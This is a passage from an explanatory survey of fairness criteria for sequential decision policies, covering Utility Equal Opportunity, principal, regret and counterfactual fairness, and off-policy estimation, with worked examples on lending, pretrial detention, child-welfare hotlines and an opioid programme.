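| Profit, scores and equality | 0.278 | 0.906 | 0.839 | 0.067 | 8.9% |

Requiring equal approval rates left both groups with lower scores than under the profit-only policy, almost doubled the gap between them, and reduced the lender's earnings by 8%. Equal approval rates didn't help because the same loan benefited the disadvantaged group less.

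Rewarding credit scores helped both groups but reduced profit by a third, or by 70% when the reward also included equality. Under the "profit and scores" policy, the gap of 0.101 favors the originally disadvantaged group. Adding the equality term narrowed that gap but widened the gap in the share of qualified people beyond its size under the profit-only policy. The best weights therefore depend on which gap matters more and how much profit the lender can give up.

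The experiment doesn't test the counterfactual condition, because it counts a person as qualified when their current credit score is high enough, whatever another policy would have done for them. The last column also compares how many people in each group are qualified, while Utility Equal Opportunity compares what qualified people receive. The results support rewarding long-term outcomes directly, but they don't support defining qualification by what other policies would have achieved.

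### Principal fairness as an alternative

Blandin and Kash present principal fairness as a special case of their framework, with a separate comparison for each stratum of people whom the decision would affect in the same way. It fits only because they replace the condition about available policies with membership of a stratum, so the two definitions compare benefits in the same way but have different rules for who is qualified.

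The advantage of principal fairness is that it doesn't require choosing thresholds or deciding how much cost is acceptable. Someone must still choose the outcome, however, and Imai and Jiang note that a decision can be fair with respect to one outcome and unfair with respect to another. For example, a judge's decisions might be fair with respect to people's risk of committing a new crime but not their risk of losing a job while in detention.

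A larger difficulty is that the number of strata grows rapidly with the number of decisions. With one yes-or-no decision and one yes-or-no outcome, there are four strata. Two decisions have four possible sequences, and a person may have either outcome after each sequence, which makes 16 strata. Ten decisions have 1,024 possible sequences, which makes $2^{1024}$ strata, far too many to compare. Utility Equal Opportunity has only two categories however long the sequence is, so it is more practical in an MDP. However, it allows unequal treatment among different kinds of qualified people.

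For single decisions, researchers can measure how far a policy is from principal fairness. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) measures the largest difference between groups in judges' decisions within each stratum, and compares cases where the judge received a pretrial risk score with cases where the judge didn't. If the score made decisions fairer for people who would reoffend only if released, for example, the difference in that stratum should be no larger with the score than without it. This method assesses fairness separately for each type of person, which a test with a single qualified set cannot do.

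### Comparing people with their own best outcome

*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) studies cases where an agency assigns each person to one of several services with limited places. A person's regret is the benefit of the service that would have been best for them minus the benefit of the one they got. Regret fairness requires average regret to be the same in each group, without sorting people into qualified and unqualified. Improvement fairness instead compares how much better off people are than they would have been with the service that was worst for them.

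The two requirements usually conflict. For each person, improvement and regret add up to the difference between their best and worst possible outcomes. If that difference is larger on average in one group, that group must have more improvement, more regret or both on average. Mashiat and colleagues prove that both gaps can be zero only if the average difference is the same in the two groups. Otherwise, as long as neither group is favoured under every allocation, some allocation favours one group by improvement and the other by regret.

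The two-round loan shows the conflict if we treat each lending policy as a service. Applicants do best when they get both loans, with a prime applicant receiving 2.5 and a subprime applicant 1.9. The worst outcome for either is 0.

| Policy | Improvement: minority, majority | Regret: minority, majority | Utility Equal Opportunity, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 1.57, 2.03 | 0.53, 0.27 | Passes |
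| Prime-only | 0.83, 1.67 | 1.27, 0.63 | Fails |
| Lend to everyone, second round only | 1.2, 1.3 | 0.9, 1.0 | Passes |
| Lend to everyone twice | 2.1, 2.3 | 0, 0 | Passes |
| Reject everyone | 0, 0 | 2.1, 2.3 | Passes |

Lending to everyone only in the second round favors the majority when measured by improvement and the minority when measured by regret, even though the lender treats all applicants alike. Regret also has an advantage over the threshold test. In the table, rejecting everyone produces the highest regret in both groups, so an auditor who looks at the amounts as well as the gap would notice the harm. Regret also depends on how much people lose, so it has no sharp boundary between 66% and 67%.

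But regret fairness does not account for what the decision-maker would have to give up. In the loan example, the only policy with no regret for anyone lends to subprime applicants in the first round, when the lender expects to lose money on those loans. Mashiat and colleagues limit the number of places in each service instead of adding a cost, but they still compare each person's outcome with the outcome under the service that would have been best for that person, whether or not a place was available.

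They applied these measures to 3,375 homeless households that had received transitional housing, rapid rehousing or emergency shelter. They defined a household's benefit from a service as its probability of not needing homeless services again within two years, which an earlier study had estimated for all three services. The average difference between the best and worst service was 0.07 for households without children and 0.04 for households with children. An allocation that gave both kinds of household the same average improvement would therefore leave those without children with 0.03 more regret on average. For the places that caseworkers had assigned, one measure showed the system favouring households with children, and the other showed it favouring those without.

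## Asking what would change if the person belonged to another group

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have been treated the same way had they belonged to another group, whereas regret compares the decision made with other possible decisions. Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced this fairness requirement for single predictions in 2017. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended it to sequences of decisions.

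The main example is PowerED, a trial of a 12-week telephone programme for people at risk of harm from opioids. Each week a reinforcement learning system chose one of three options for each patient: an automated call of under five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, or 20 minutes with a counsellor, whose time was scarce. It based the choice on patients' own reports of their pain and opioid use. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, even though they are more sensitive to pain. The system could therefore give Hispanic patients less time with counsellors even if it had no data on ethnicity.

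### The same patient with a different group

To work out what a patient would have reported as a member of another group, Wang and colleagues use a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that calculates each variable from its direct causes and an unobserved background factor. In PowERED's case, next week's pain report depends on the patient's group, this week's report, the call the patient received and background factors such as a bad night's sleep. The calculation has three steps:

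1. Infer the background factors from the patient's record.
2. Change the group in the equations.
3. Recalculate the record with the same background factors and the same past calls, and apply the policy to the result.

Let $h_t$ be a patient's history up to week $t$, including their group $z$, and let $\bar U_t(h_t)$ be the background factors inferred from it. The policy $\pi_t$ is counterfactually fair in that week if, for every other group $z'$ and every action $a$,

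$$P^{\pi_t}\big(A_t^{Z\leftarrow z'}(\bar U_t(h_t)) = a\big) = P^{\pi_t}\big(A_t^{Z\leftarrow z}(\bar U_t(h_t)) = a\big).$$

The left side is the chance of action $a$ with the patient's group changed to $z'$, and the right side is the chance with the group unchanged.

The definition keeps past actions fixed because whether a policy counts as fair would otherwise depend on which policy collected the data. As a result, it doesn't require anyone to make up for earlier unfairness. If an earlier system denied a patient a counsellor because of ethnicity, the definition compares this patient with a version of the same patient who belongs to another group but also had no counsellor. Wang and colleagues give a stricter version in which the decision must also be the same whatever actions the person received before. This version corrects for past unfairness, but the best policy that satisfies it achieves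 less because it can't use what happened after each action.

### A process in which every policy is fair

Wang and colleagues replace each patient's report with a list of the reports the patient would have made in each group. The list is the same whichever group the patient really belongs to, so a policy that sees only these lists, the corresponding rewards and the past actions can't treat the patient differently by group. They also prove that, if the dynamics stay the same over time, the best policy of this kind needs only the current list, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find it.

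Nobody observes the full list, so the method has to estimate it. It assumes that background factors simply add to or subtract from the report and the reward. Suppose first-week pain reports average 6 among majority patients and 4 among minority patients, and one minority patient reports 5.

1. **First week.** The patient's report is 1 above the minority average, so as a majority patient they would have reported 7. The new state is the pair (7, 5). A majority patient who reports 7 has the same pair.
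2. **Later weeks.** A model fitted to the data predicts the next report from the group, the current report and the call. Suppose that after a short call it predicts 1 plus 0.8 times the current report for the majority, and 0.5 plus 0.7 times the current report for the minority. The prediction for this patient is 4.0. If the patient reports 4.5, the background factor is 0.5. The majority version starts from 7, which gives a prediction of 6.6 and a report of 7.1. The new pair is (7.1, 4.5).
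3. **Rewards.** The method estimates the reward in each group in the same way, then averages these rewards using each group's share of the population.
4. **Learning.** A standard algorithm learns a policy from the transformed records. Wang and colleagues use fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly refits an estimate of $Q^{*}$ to past data.

Fairness depends only on transforming the states. Averaging the rewards is meant to make the learned policy the most valuable one for the real population. Once the policy is in use, the system must store each patient's estimated list, because each week's calculation starts from the previous one. Wang and colleagues prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks as the estimates of the lists and of $Q^{*}$ improve.

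In the first week, the pair contains only information about how far the patient is from their own group's average. In the model, background factors are also independent of group. A counterfactually fair first decision therefore gives both groups each type of call at equal rates, which is demographic parity. Demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness, because the rates can be equal regardless of which members of each group get the calls.

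### Matching ranks instead of distances

Adding and subtracting gives the wrong answer when reports are more spread out in one group. Suppose first-week reports range evenly from 2 to 10 in the majority and from 2 to 6 in the minority. The averages are still 6 and 4. A minority patient who reports 5 ranks above 75% of their group. The majority report with the same rank is 8, but adding and subtracting gives 7.

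*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) uses the rank of the patient's report. In later weeks, this is its rank among the reports that people with the same group, previous report and call would make. The method then looks up the report with that rank for the counterfactual version of the patient. The rest of the procedure is the same as before.

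The new method requires each report and reward to rise strictly with a single background factor, which can combine several influences. Additive background factors always meet this condition, so the new method covers every case the old one does, and more. It still fails if something raises reports in one group and lowers them in another. It also needs more computation because it must estimate many percentiles, usually separately for each variable, while the older method estimates only averages. The newer proof also drops a fixed limit on the errors in the estimated lists, which is an improvement because these errors can build up from week to week.

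In simulations where background factors don't simply add up, with training data on 100 to 2,000 people, the new method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random, and it became fairer with more data. It achieved a higher return than Wang and colleagues' method, but a lower return than a policy that ignored fairness.

Both papers also analysed the records of 207 PowerED patients. The table shows the share of decisions that would change if the patient belonged to another group.

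| Analysis and policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, uses the attribute | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 2025, leaves it out | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2025, Wang and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 2026, uses the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 2026, leaves it out | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2026, Wang and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
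| 2026, distribution mapping | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The policy that used the attribute tended to favour younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. Leaving the attribute out removed most of the unfairness, and the causal methods removed some of the rest. Distribution mapping did clearly better for ethnicity. It did slightly worse for sex, possibly because sex has little effect on pain reports and the correction therefore added more error than it removed.

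These figures are less reliable than they look. Nobody can observe what a patient would have reported in another group, so both papers had to measure unfairness with estimated counterfactuals. The 2026 paper used estimates from its own method, which probably favours that method in the comparison.

Fairness also seems to reduce the reward very little in this study. In the 2025 analysis, the total discounted reward was between 56.9 and 57.3 for the policies that used the attribute and between 56.9 and 57.1 for the fair ones. But choosing calls at random, which is perfectly fair, still scored 56.5 to 56.7. Because ignoring the patient's condition altogether lowers the reward by only about 1%, these data aren't enough to tell how much fairness would reduce the reward where the choice of action matters more.

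### Allowing some effects of group membership

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of group membership on a decision, including effects that some people consider legitimate. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2018) removes only the effects that follow causal paths judged impermissible.

One example is a child-welfare hotline that decides whether to send a caseworker. It is clearly impermissible for race to affect this decision directly, but an effect through something that predicts abuse may be acceptable. Suppose the hotline considers race and whether the agency has received earlier reports about a family.

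| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Families with earlier reports | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of a visit with earlier reports | 80% | 70% |
| Chance of a visit without them | 40% | 30% |
| Overall chance of a visit | 60% | 42% |

If group 1 had earlier reports as rarely as group 2 does, its overall chance of a visit would be 52%. Of the 18-point gap, 10 points are therefore a direct effect of group and 8 points come through earlier reports. In symbols, where $M(s')$ is the value that the intermediate factor would have in group $s'$, the direct effect is

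$$\mathbb{E}[A(s, M(s'))] - \mathbb{E}[A(s')].$$

Under a rule that forbids only the direct path, the hotline must remove the 10 points but can keep the 8. Counterfactual fairness would remove all 18. Nabi and colleagues don't say which paths are acceptable in general, and would leave that to policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public. The choice matters a great deal here, since neighbours or teachers may report some families more readily because of their race.

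To learn a policy, Nabi and colleagues first find the probability distribution that is closest to the real data while keeping the forbidden effects at zero or within a small tolerance. They call this distribution a "fair world" and adapt standard methods, including Q-learning, to find the best policy in it. They correct only the models of group membership and of the intermediate factors, so the forbidden effects stay at zero in the fair world whatever decision rule the agency adopts and however its decisions affect families. As in Wang and colleagues' transformed process, the learner can then look for the best policy without any further fairness constraint.

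When a real family calls, its record comes from the actual world, and *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) notes that there is no obvious principled way to know what that record would have been in the fair world. Nabi and colleagues therefore ignore the family's own race and intermediate factors, and either average over the values these could have in the fair world or draw new ones at random. In the illustration, the hotline would lose the information about earlier reports, even though that path is permissible. Wang and colleagues avoid this loss by estimating each person's counterfactual record, but this requires stronger assumptions about background factors. For predictions, *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) derives exact formulas for the most accurate predictor that satisfies such constraints.

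### Equal decisions with unequal consequences

Treating people alike doesn't guarantee that they benefit equally. For example, a training programme might admit men and women at the same rate, but caring duties might prevent more of the women from finishing it. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) presents a method for learning policies that control such gaps in outcomes. The method uses data collected under an earlier policy, because trying out actions on people can be expensive or unethical.

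*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (January 2026) defines counterfactual versions of action fairness and outcome fairness for a single yes-or-no decision. In its example, Nancy scores 59 on an admissions test but would have scored 50 as a man. Action fairness requires her chance of admission to be the same in both cases, and outcome fairness requires the same of her chance of graduating with honours.

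This requirement differs from giving men and women with the same score the same chance. If being a woman adds 9 points to everyone's score, a man who scores 59 would have scored 68 as a woman, so the university has to treat him like a woman who scored 68, not like Nancy. If a higher score never lowers an applicant's chance, the university can satisfy both requirements only by giving every applicant the same chance.

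A policy that satisfies both action and outcome fairness may not exist. If one group does better than the other under either decision, giving both groups the same chance of admission cannot equalize their expected outcomes. Such a policy can exist if one group does better when admitted and the other does better when refused. Suppose admitted men do 0.3 better than admitted women, and refused women do 0.1 better than refused men. Admitting everyone with a probability of one quarter then makes the expected outcomes equal. The paper proves that the policy satisfying both conditions is unique when it exists.

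That can leave both groups worse off. In the earlier example, a loan brings applicants an average benefit of 1.4 in group A and 0.8 in group B, and a refusal brings 0. Approving both groups at any equal rate above zero gives group A a higher average benefit, so the only policy that is fair in both senses is to refuse everyone.

The paper's method looks for policies where neither kind of unfairness can be reduced without increasing the other, then picks the most valuable one. If a doubly fair policy exists, it is the only candidate, so an exact version of the method would refuse everyone in this example. In practice, the method allows some slack.

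The paper reports tests on two datasets, with women and men as the groups. The first contains 18,276 Belgian motor insurance policies, and the decision is whether to classify a driver as high-risk. The second covers 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme with 179 places. The table gives the results for the counterfactual versions. Unfairness is the average squared difference between a person's treatment or expected outcome in their own group and in the other group.

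| Data and policy | Value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, most valuable | −9.38 | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| Insurance, action fairness only | −10.40 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Insurance, outcome fairness only | −10.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Insurance, both | −10.18 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Training, most valuable | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Training, action fairness only | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
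| Training, outcome fairness only | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Training, both | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In the insurance data, equal treatment alone left almost half of the unfairness in outcomes. Aiming for both kinds of fairness worked hardly better than aiming for fair outcomes alone. These results are partly artificial because the dataset has no premiums. The researchers generated them with a formula that includes a charge for gender, which built some of the outcome gap into the data. In the training data, aiming for both kinds of fairness kept nearly all of the value and removed most of the unfairness in admissions, but only about half of the unfairness in outcomes.

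### Fair treatment that helps nobody

A lender who refuses everyone is counterfactually fair, however many applicants would have gained from a loan, because each would also have been refused as a member of the other group. The lender also satisfies outcome fairness if a refusal brings everyone the same benefit. Counterfactual fairness therefore doesn't answer Blandin and Kash's criticism, which is about the good outcomes that other decisions would have brought.

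Universal refusal also satisfies Utility Equal Opportunity, so this example doesn't separate the two requirements, but the two-round loan example does. In that example, one third of minority applicants and two thirds of majority applicants are prime. Wang and colleagues' model assumes that background factors are independent of group, so this difference has to be an effect of group membership in the model.

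Suppose that a background factor ranks the applicants in each group from worst to best. The top third are prime in either group and the bottom third are subprime in either group. The middle third would be prime in the majority but subprime in the minority. The lender's most profitable policy gives people in the middle third a first loan only if they belong to the majority, so it isn't counterfactually fair. (A rule that permitted the path from group to type to decision would accept it. It would also accept lending only to prime applicants.)

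A lender who sees only type and group can't tell which subprime minority applicants are in the middle third. Neither method for estimating counterfactuals helps, because a label with two values doesn't reveal the background factor. The lender can be sure of treating everyone fairly only by giving all applicants the same chance of a loan in each round.

If the groups are equal in size and the lender lends to everyone in the second round, it earns an average of 4.2 by granting every first loan and 4.25 by refusing them all. The most profitable fair policy is therefore to refuse all first loans. The fairness requirement lowers prime applicants' expected benefit from 2.5 to 1.4 and the lender's average earnings by 0.05, while subprime applicants still get 1.1.

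Utility Equal Opportunity can detect the problem, depending on the threshold. If a good outcome means a benefit of at least 1.2, every applicant is still qualified, but only prime applicants reach 1.2 under the fair policy. The policy fails the criterion because a third of the minority and two thirds of the majority get a good outcome.

Conversely, a policy can satisfy Utility Equal Opportunity and still fail counterfactual fairness. Suppose each group has 100 qualified applicants, 50 in the north of a city and 50 in the south, and where they live doesn't depend on their group. A loan brings each of them a benefit of 1.4. The lender approves only minority applicants from the north and majority applicants from the south. Half of the qualified people in each group get a good outcome and both groups have an average benefit of 0.7, so the policy satisfies both forms of Utility Equal Opportunity.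 But all 200 applicants would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group, so the policy gets the worst possible score for counterfactual fairness.

The main argument for counterfactual fairness is that it protects individuals. A university that must admit equal shares of qualified men and women could choose only women who had faced few barriers in school, and comparing group averages would not reveal this. Counterfactual fairness can also correct for distorted measurements, such as pain reports that understate one group's pain. It doesn't require anyone to define a benefit or set a threshold.

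The argument for Utility Equal Opportunity is that people need loans, medical care or release from custody, and equal treatment is worth little to them if they are all denied. It is also easier to check than a criterion that asks what would change if the person belonged to another group, because a lender can learn what a loan does by granting some at random, while no experiment can give an applicant a different race from birth.

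Requiring both can cost the lender very little. In the two-round loan with a threshold of 1.2, the lender could grant one in eight first loans by lottery, whatever the applicant's type or group, and lend to everyone in the second round. Subprime applicants' expected benefit rises from 1.1 to 1.2 and prime applicants' from 1.4 to about 1.54. This policy satisfies both requirements, and the lender earns less than 0.01 per applicant less than under counterfactual fairness alone.

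## Estimating rewards that were never observed

Utility Equal Opportunity depends on what people would have received under policies that nobody followed. Blandin and Kash only briefly discuss how to estimate this. They suggest using methods from causal inference or from off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how another would perform. Whether this works depends on what information a fairness test requires.

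### Average outcomes and one person's outcome

A known MDP determines the expected benefit of any policy from any starting state. In the two-round loan example, a subprime applicant who gets only the second loan has an expected benefit of 1.1, and the lender can calculate this without making the loan. But the MDP doesn't determine what would have happened to a particular applicant if the lender had decided differently.

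Suppose 60% of defendants would commit no new crime if released, and 60% would commit none if detained. Very different populations fit these figures.

| Stratum | If the decision changes nobody's behaviour | If it changes as many people as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 20% |
| Backlash | 0% | 40% |
| Preventable | 0% | 40% |
| Dangerous | 40% | 0% |

The backlash share could be anything from 0 to 40%. A randomized experiment wouldn't narrow this range, because each person experiences only one of the two decisions. It would only measure the two 60% figures more precisely.

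The safe and backlash strata together make up 60% of defendants in both columns. These defendants would not reoffend if released, so Blandin and Kash count them as qualified. We can therefore apply their test knowing only what defendants would do if released, but to apply principal fairness we must also know what they would do if detained.

| Test | What it needs to know about decisions not taken |
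|---|---|
| Demographic parity, for a policy already in use | Nothing |
| The 2017 rule against favouring worse actions | The decision-maker's expected return from each action |
| Equal opportunity, qualified at the first application | The chance of repaying a first loan |
| Utility Equal Opportunity, two-round loan | The expected benefit and cost of other policies |
| Utility Equal Opportunity, release decisions | How likely people are to reoffend if released |
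| Principal fairness | What each person would do under both decisions |

(Counterfactual fairness has a separate problem, since it needs estimates of what would change with a person's group.)

*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) shows that, in general, even unlimited data is not enough to evaluate principal fairness. Imai and Jiang write that an auditor can evaluate it if recorded features account for the judge's decisions. But their theorem linking the strata to observable data also assumes monotonicity, which here means that detention never causes a crime. Under that assumption, no one is in the backlash stratum, and two averages determine the sizes of the other three. If 60% of people would commit no crime when released and 75% would commit none when detained, 60% are safe, 15% are preventable and 25% are dangerous.

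Monotonicity may be reasonable for many decisions, but not in Blandin and Kash's example, which includes backlash people.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

An auditor can estimate the release rate among people who would not reoffend if released. Suppose a judge has decided 200 cases from one group, and the recorded features divide them into low-risk and high-risk cases.

| | Low risk | High risk |
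|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 80 | 20 |
| Released and committed no new crime | 72 | 10 |
| Estimated to commit none if all were released | 90 | 50 |

The last row assumes that the people the judge detained would have behaved like the released people with the same recorded risk. The judge released 82 of the estimated 140 people who would not reoffend, or 59%. In symbols, where $\mu(X)$ is the chance of a new crime among released people with features $X$, the release rate in group $z$ is

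$$\frac{P(\text{released and no new crime} \mid Z=z)}{\mathbb{E}[1-\mu(X) \mid Z=z]}.$$

The auditor would then compare this rate with the other group's.

This estimate depends on three assumptions. The first, overlap, is that people with every combination of features have some chance of release. The second is that there are no unrecorded causes, so among people with the same features, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave if released. The third is that one person's behaviour doesn't depend on decisions about others.

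Records can't confirm the second assumption. Suppose the judge noticed warning signs that weren't in the files, and only 30% instead of 50% of the detained high-risk people would have avoided a new crime. The high-risk total then falls from 50 to 34, and the release rate rises from 59% to 66%. An error of that size in one group could create or hide a gap between groups.

### Importance weighting and doubly robust estimation

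Off-policy evaluation applies the same reasoning to any policy. Suppose $n$ records come from an old policy $b$, and record $i$ contains a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and a reward $r_i$. Importance weighting estimates the value of a new policy $\pi$ as

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{b(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i.$$

Records of actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one get more weight. In the illustration, the new policy releases everyone, and the reward is 1 for no new crime. The judge released 80% of low-risk people, so each one released has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Each released high-risk person has a weight of 5, and people the judge detained have a weight of 0. The weighted counts of people with no new crime are 72 × 1.25 = 90 for the low-risk group and 10 × 5 = 50 for the high-risk group, as in the table.

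Regression is another option. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* fits a model $\hat r(s,a)$ of the reward from each action and averages its predictions under the new policy. Importance weighting gives wrong answers if the auditor misjudges how the old policy made decisions, and regression does if the reward model is wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines them and needs only one of the two to be right:

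$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{b(a_i \mid s_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 80% of people in both risk categories would commit no crime if released, which is 80 people in each category. The second term adds 1.25 × (72 − 64) = 10 for the low-risk cases and 5 × (10 − 16) = −30 for the high-risk cases, so the corrected totals are 90 and 50. If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero, so the weights don't matter.

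In practice both are slightly wrong. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, prove that the resulting error in their estimates depends on the product of the two errors. If each is around 0.1, the product is around 0.01.

In a sequence of decisions, the ratios for all rounds have to be multiplied together. If the old policy tossed a coin in each of ten rounds, a new policy without randomness would match only one sequence in 1,024, and that sequence would have a weight of 1,024. The estimate would depend on very few people. The doubly robust correction can be applied backwards from the last round:

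$$\hat V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Here $\hat V(s_t)$ and $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ come from a fitted model, and $\hat V_{t+1}$ is the corrected estimate from the next round. A good model leaves little to correct, which reduces the noise, but the estimator still multiplies the weights across rounds.

If the state contains everything relevant, the lender needs less data. It can estimate the transition probabilities and rewards by counting, then calculate the value of any policy in the estimated MDP. This requires data on every action in every state that matters, but not on every sequence of actions. For Utility Equal Opportunity, the lender would do the calculation once with its own rewards and once with the applicants' benefits.

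### Fifty loans to a thousand applicants

In the two-round example, subprime applicants are qualified if their chance of repaying a second loan is at least 2/3. Suppose the lender doesn't know this chance. It once offered second-round loans to 50 of 1,000 subprime applicants, chosen at random, and 35 repaid. The estimated repayment rate is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{50}}, \quad \text{or roughly } 0.57 \text{ to } 0.83.$$

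The cut-off lies inside this interval, so the data can't settle whether a policy of lending only to prime applicants passes Utility Equal Opportunity.

Excluding the cut-off of 2/3 would take about 730 loans with the same observed repayment rate of 70%. Even if the true rate is 70%, a sample of that size has only about an even chance of excluding the cut-off, because the observed rate is about as likely to fall below 70% as above it. An 80% chance would take about 1,500 loans, which is more than the number of applicants.

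The calculation also assumes that the lender chose the 50 at random. If a loan officer picked the most promising applicants, 70% is probably too high for the rest. Without any assumption about the other 950, the repayment rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 3.5% to 98.5%.

This is called the selective labels problem, because past decisions select whose outcomes become known. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which methods for correcting unfairness were not enough to achieve parity on such data, including data on loan approvals.

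If the lender has never approved a subprime applicant, there is no overlap. Importance weighting would divide by zero, and a regression could only extrapolate from prime applicants' results. A policy that never lends to a group therefore produces no evidence against itself. Under Blandin and Kash's definition, refusing people can't make them unqualified, but it can hide the fact that they are qualified. An auditor should report the result as unknown, because treating missing evidence as a pass would let the lender pass by refusing everyone in the group.

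A common response to poor overlap is to drop the cases where the decision was almost certain. In data from a child-welfare hotline, Mishler and colleagues removed the roughly 20% of calls whose estimated chance of an investigation was above 99%. They report that keeping these calls made little difference to the results. Dropping such cases makes sense for a tool that supports difficult decisions, but a fairness audit that did the same could leave out the people whom an institution always refuses.

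### Risk scores based on past decisions

Much of the practical experience with these methods comes from problems that involve a single decision. Coston and colleagues studied the same hotline, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using data on more than 30,000 calls. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and the outcome is whether someone refers the family again within six months.

A standard model learns from what happened after every call. If investigations help, investigated families will look low-risk in the data, and the model may advise against investigating similar families. Coston and colleagues instead trained a model to predict what would happen without an investigation, using only calls that staff did not investigate. They then used doubly robust estimates to evaluate both models on all calls.

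The standard model seemed better when judged by recorded outcomes, but the doubly robust estimates favoured the new model. In simulated data where the right answer was known, the usual comparison based on recorded outcomes also favoured the wrong model, and the doubly robust estimates were closest to the truth.

The real data allowed a partial check because social workers later placed some of the children outside their homes. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, the standard model would have missed nearly half of these serious cases, and the new model would have missed 27%.

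The choice of method also affected the fairness results. The new model's predictions seemed less accurate for Black families than for white ones when judged by recorded outcomes, but the doubly robust estimates showed accurate predictions for both groups. Staff had investigated Black families more often, and Coston and colleagues attribute the apparent inaccuracy to these investigations, which they say reduced the risk.

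Mishler and colleagues developed a method for correcting an existing risk score $S$. Their requirement, counterfactual equalized odds, is

$$P(S=1 \mid Y^0=y, Z=0) = P(S=1 \mid Y^0=y, Z=1) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1.$$

$Y^0$ is the outcome without an intervention, such as whether a defendant would reoffend if released. Among people who would reoffend, the score must mark the same share of each group as high-risk, and the same must hold among people who would not. If a judge detained exactly the people with a high-risk score, the requirement for those who would not reoffend ($y=0$) would be Blandin and Kash's test for release decisions.

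Using recorded outcomes can harm the group that needs more help. In Mishler and colleagues' simulation, a school uses a score to find students who will fail without a tutor. In the past, 60% of the minority students who needed a tutor got one, compared with 40% of the majority students. The score has equal error rates for the two groups when measured against recorded outcomes. If tutoring always works, it follows from their numbers that the score identifies only 38% of minority students who need a tutor and 52% of majority students. More of the minority students had passed with a tutor's help and were therefore counted as not needing one.

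The correction method changes some scores at random, with probabilities that depend only on a person's score and group. A small linear program sets these probabilities using doubly robust estimates. Mishler and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, using records of 5,278 defendants in Florida. They allowed each error rate to differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points.

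| Estimated error | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would not reoffend if released, but scored high-risk | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| Would reoffend if released, but scored low-risk | 30% | 53% | 36% | 41% |

The method changed 9% of scores, and the overall error rate rose from 36% to 39%. It narrowed the gap in the first row mostly by giving high-risk scores to more white defendants who would not have reoffended, which is levelling down again. Mishler and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method and avoid strong conclusions about COMPAS. They had data on only a few features and had to infer from jail dates whom the court had released before trial.

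### Bounds when the MDP doesn't determine the answer

Some questions about individuals have no single answer even when the MDP is known exactly. A person the lender refused may ask whether a loan would have prevented their later financial trouble. Answering this requires a structural causal model, as counterfactual fairness does, and many such models fit the same MDP but can give different answers.

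Earlier researchers often chose one, usually the Gumbel-max model, which gives a single answer. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, instead calculate the range of answers across all the causal models that fit. Suppose an outcome occurred that had probability $q$ under the action taken, and let $p$ be the probability of some other outcome under a different action. With no further assumptions, the chance that the different action would have led to that other outcome for this person is between

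$$\max\Big(0, \frac{p-(1-q)}{q}\Big) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\Big(1, \frac{p}{q}\Big).$$

In the 60% example, 40% of detained people reoffend, so $q = 0.4$ and $p = 0.6$. The chance that a detained person who reoffends would have committed no crime if released is between 0 and 100%, which is uninformative. If 90% of people committed no crime when released, the range would be 75% to 100%. The judge could then conclude that detention probably made things worse for this person.

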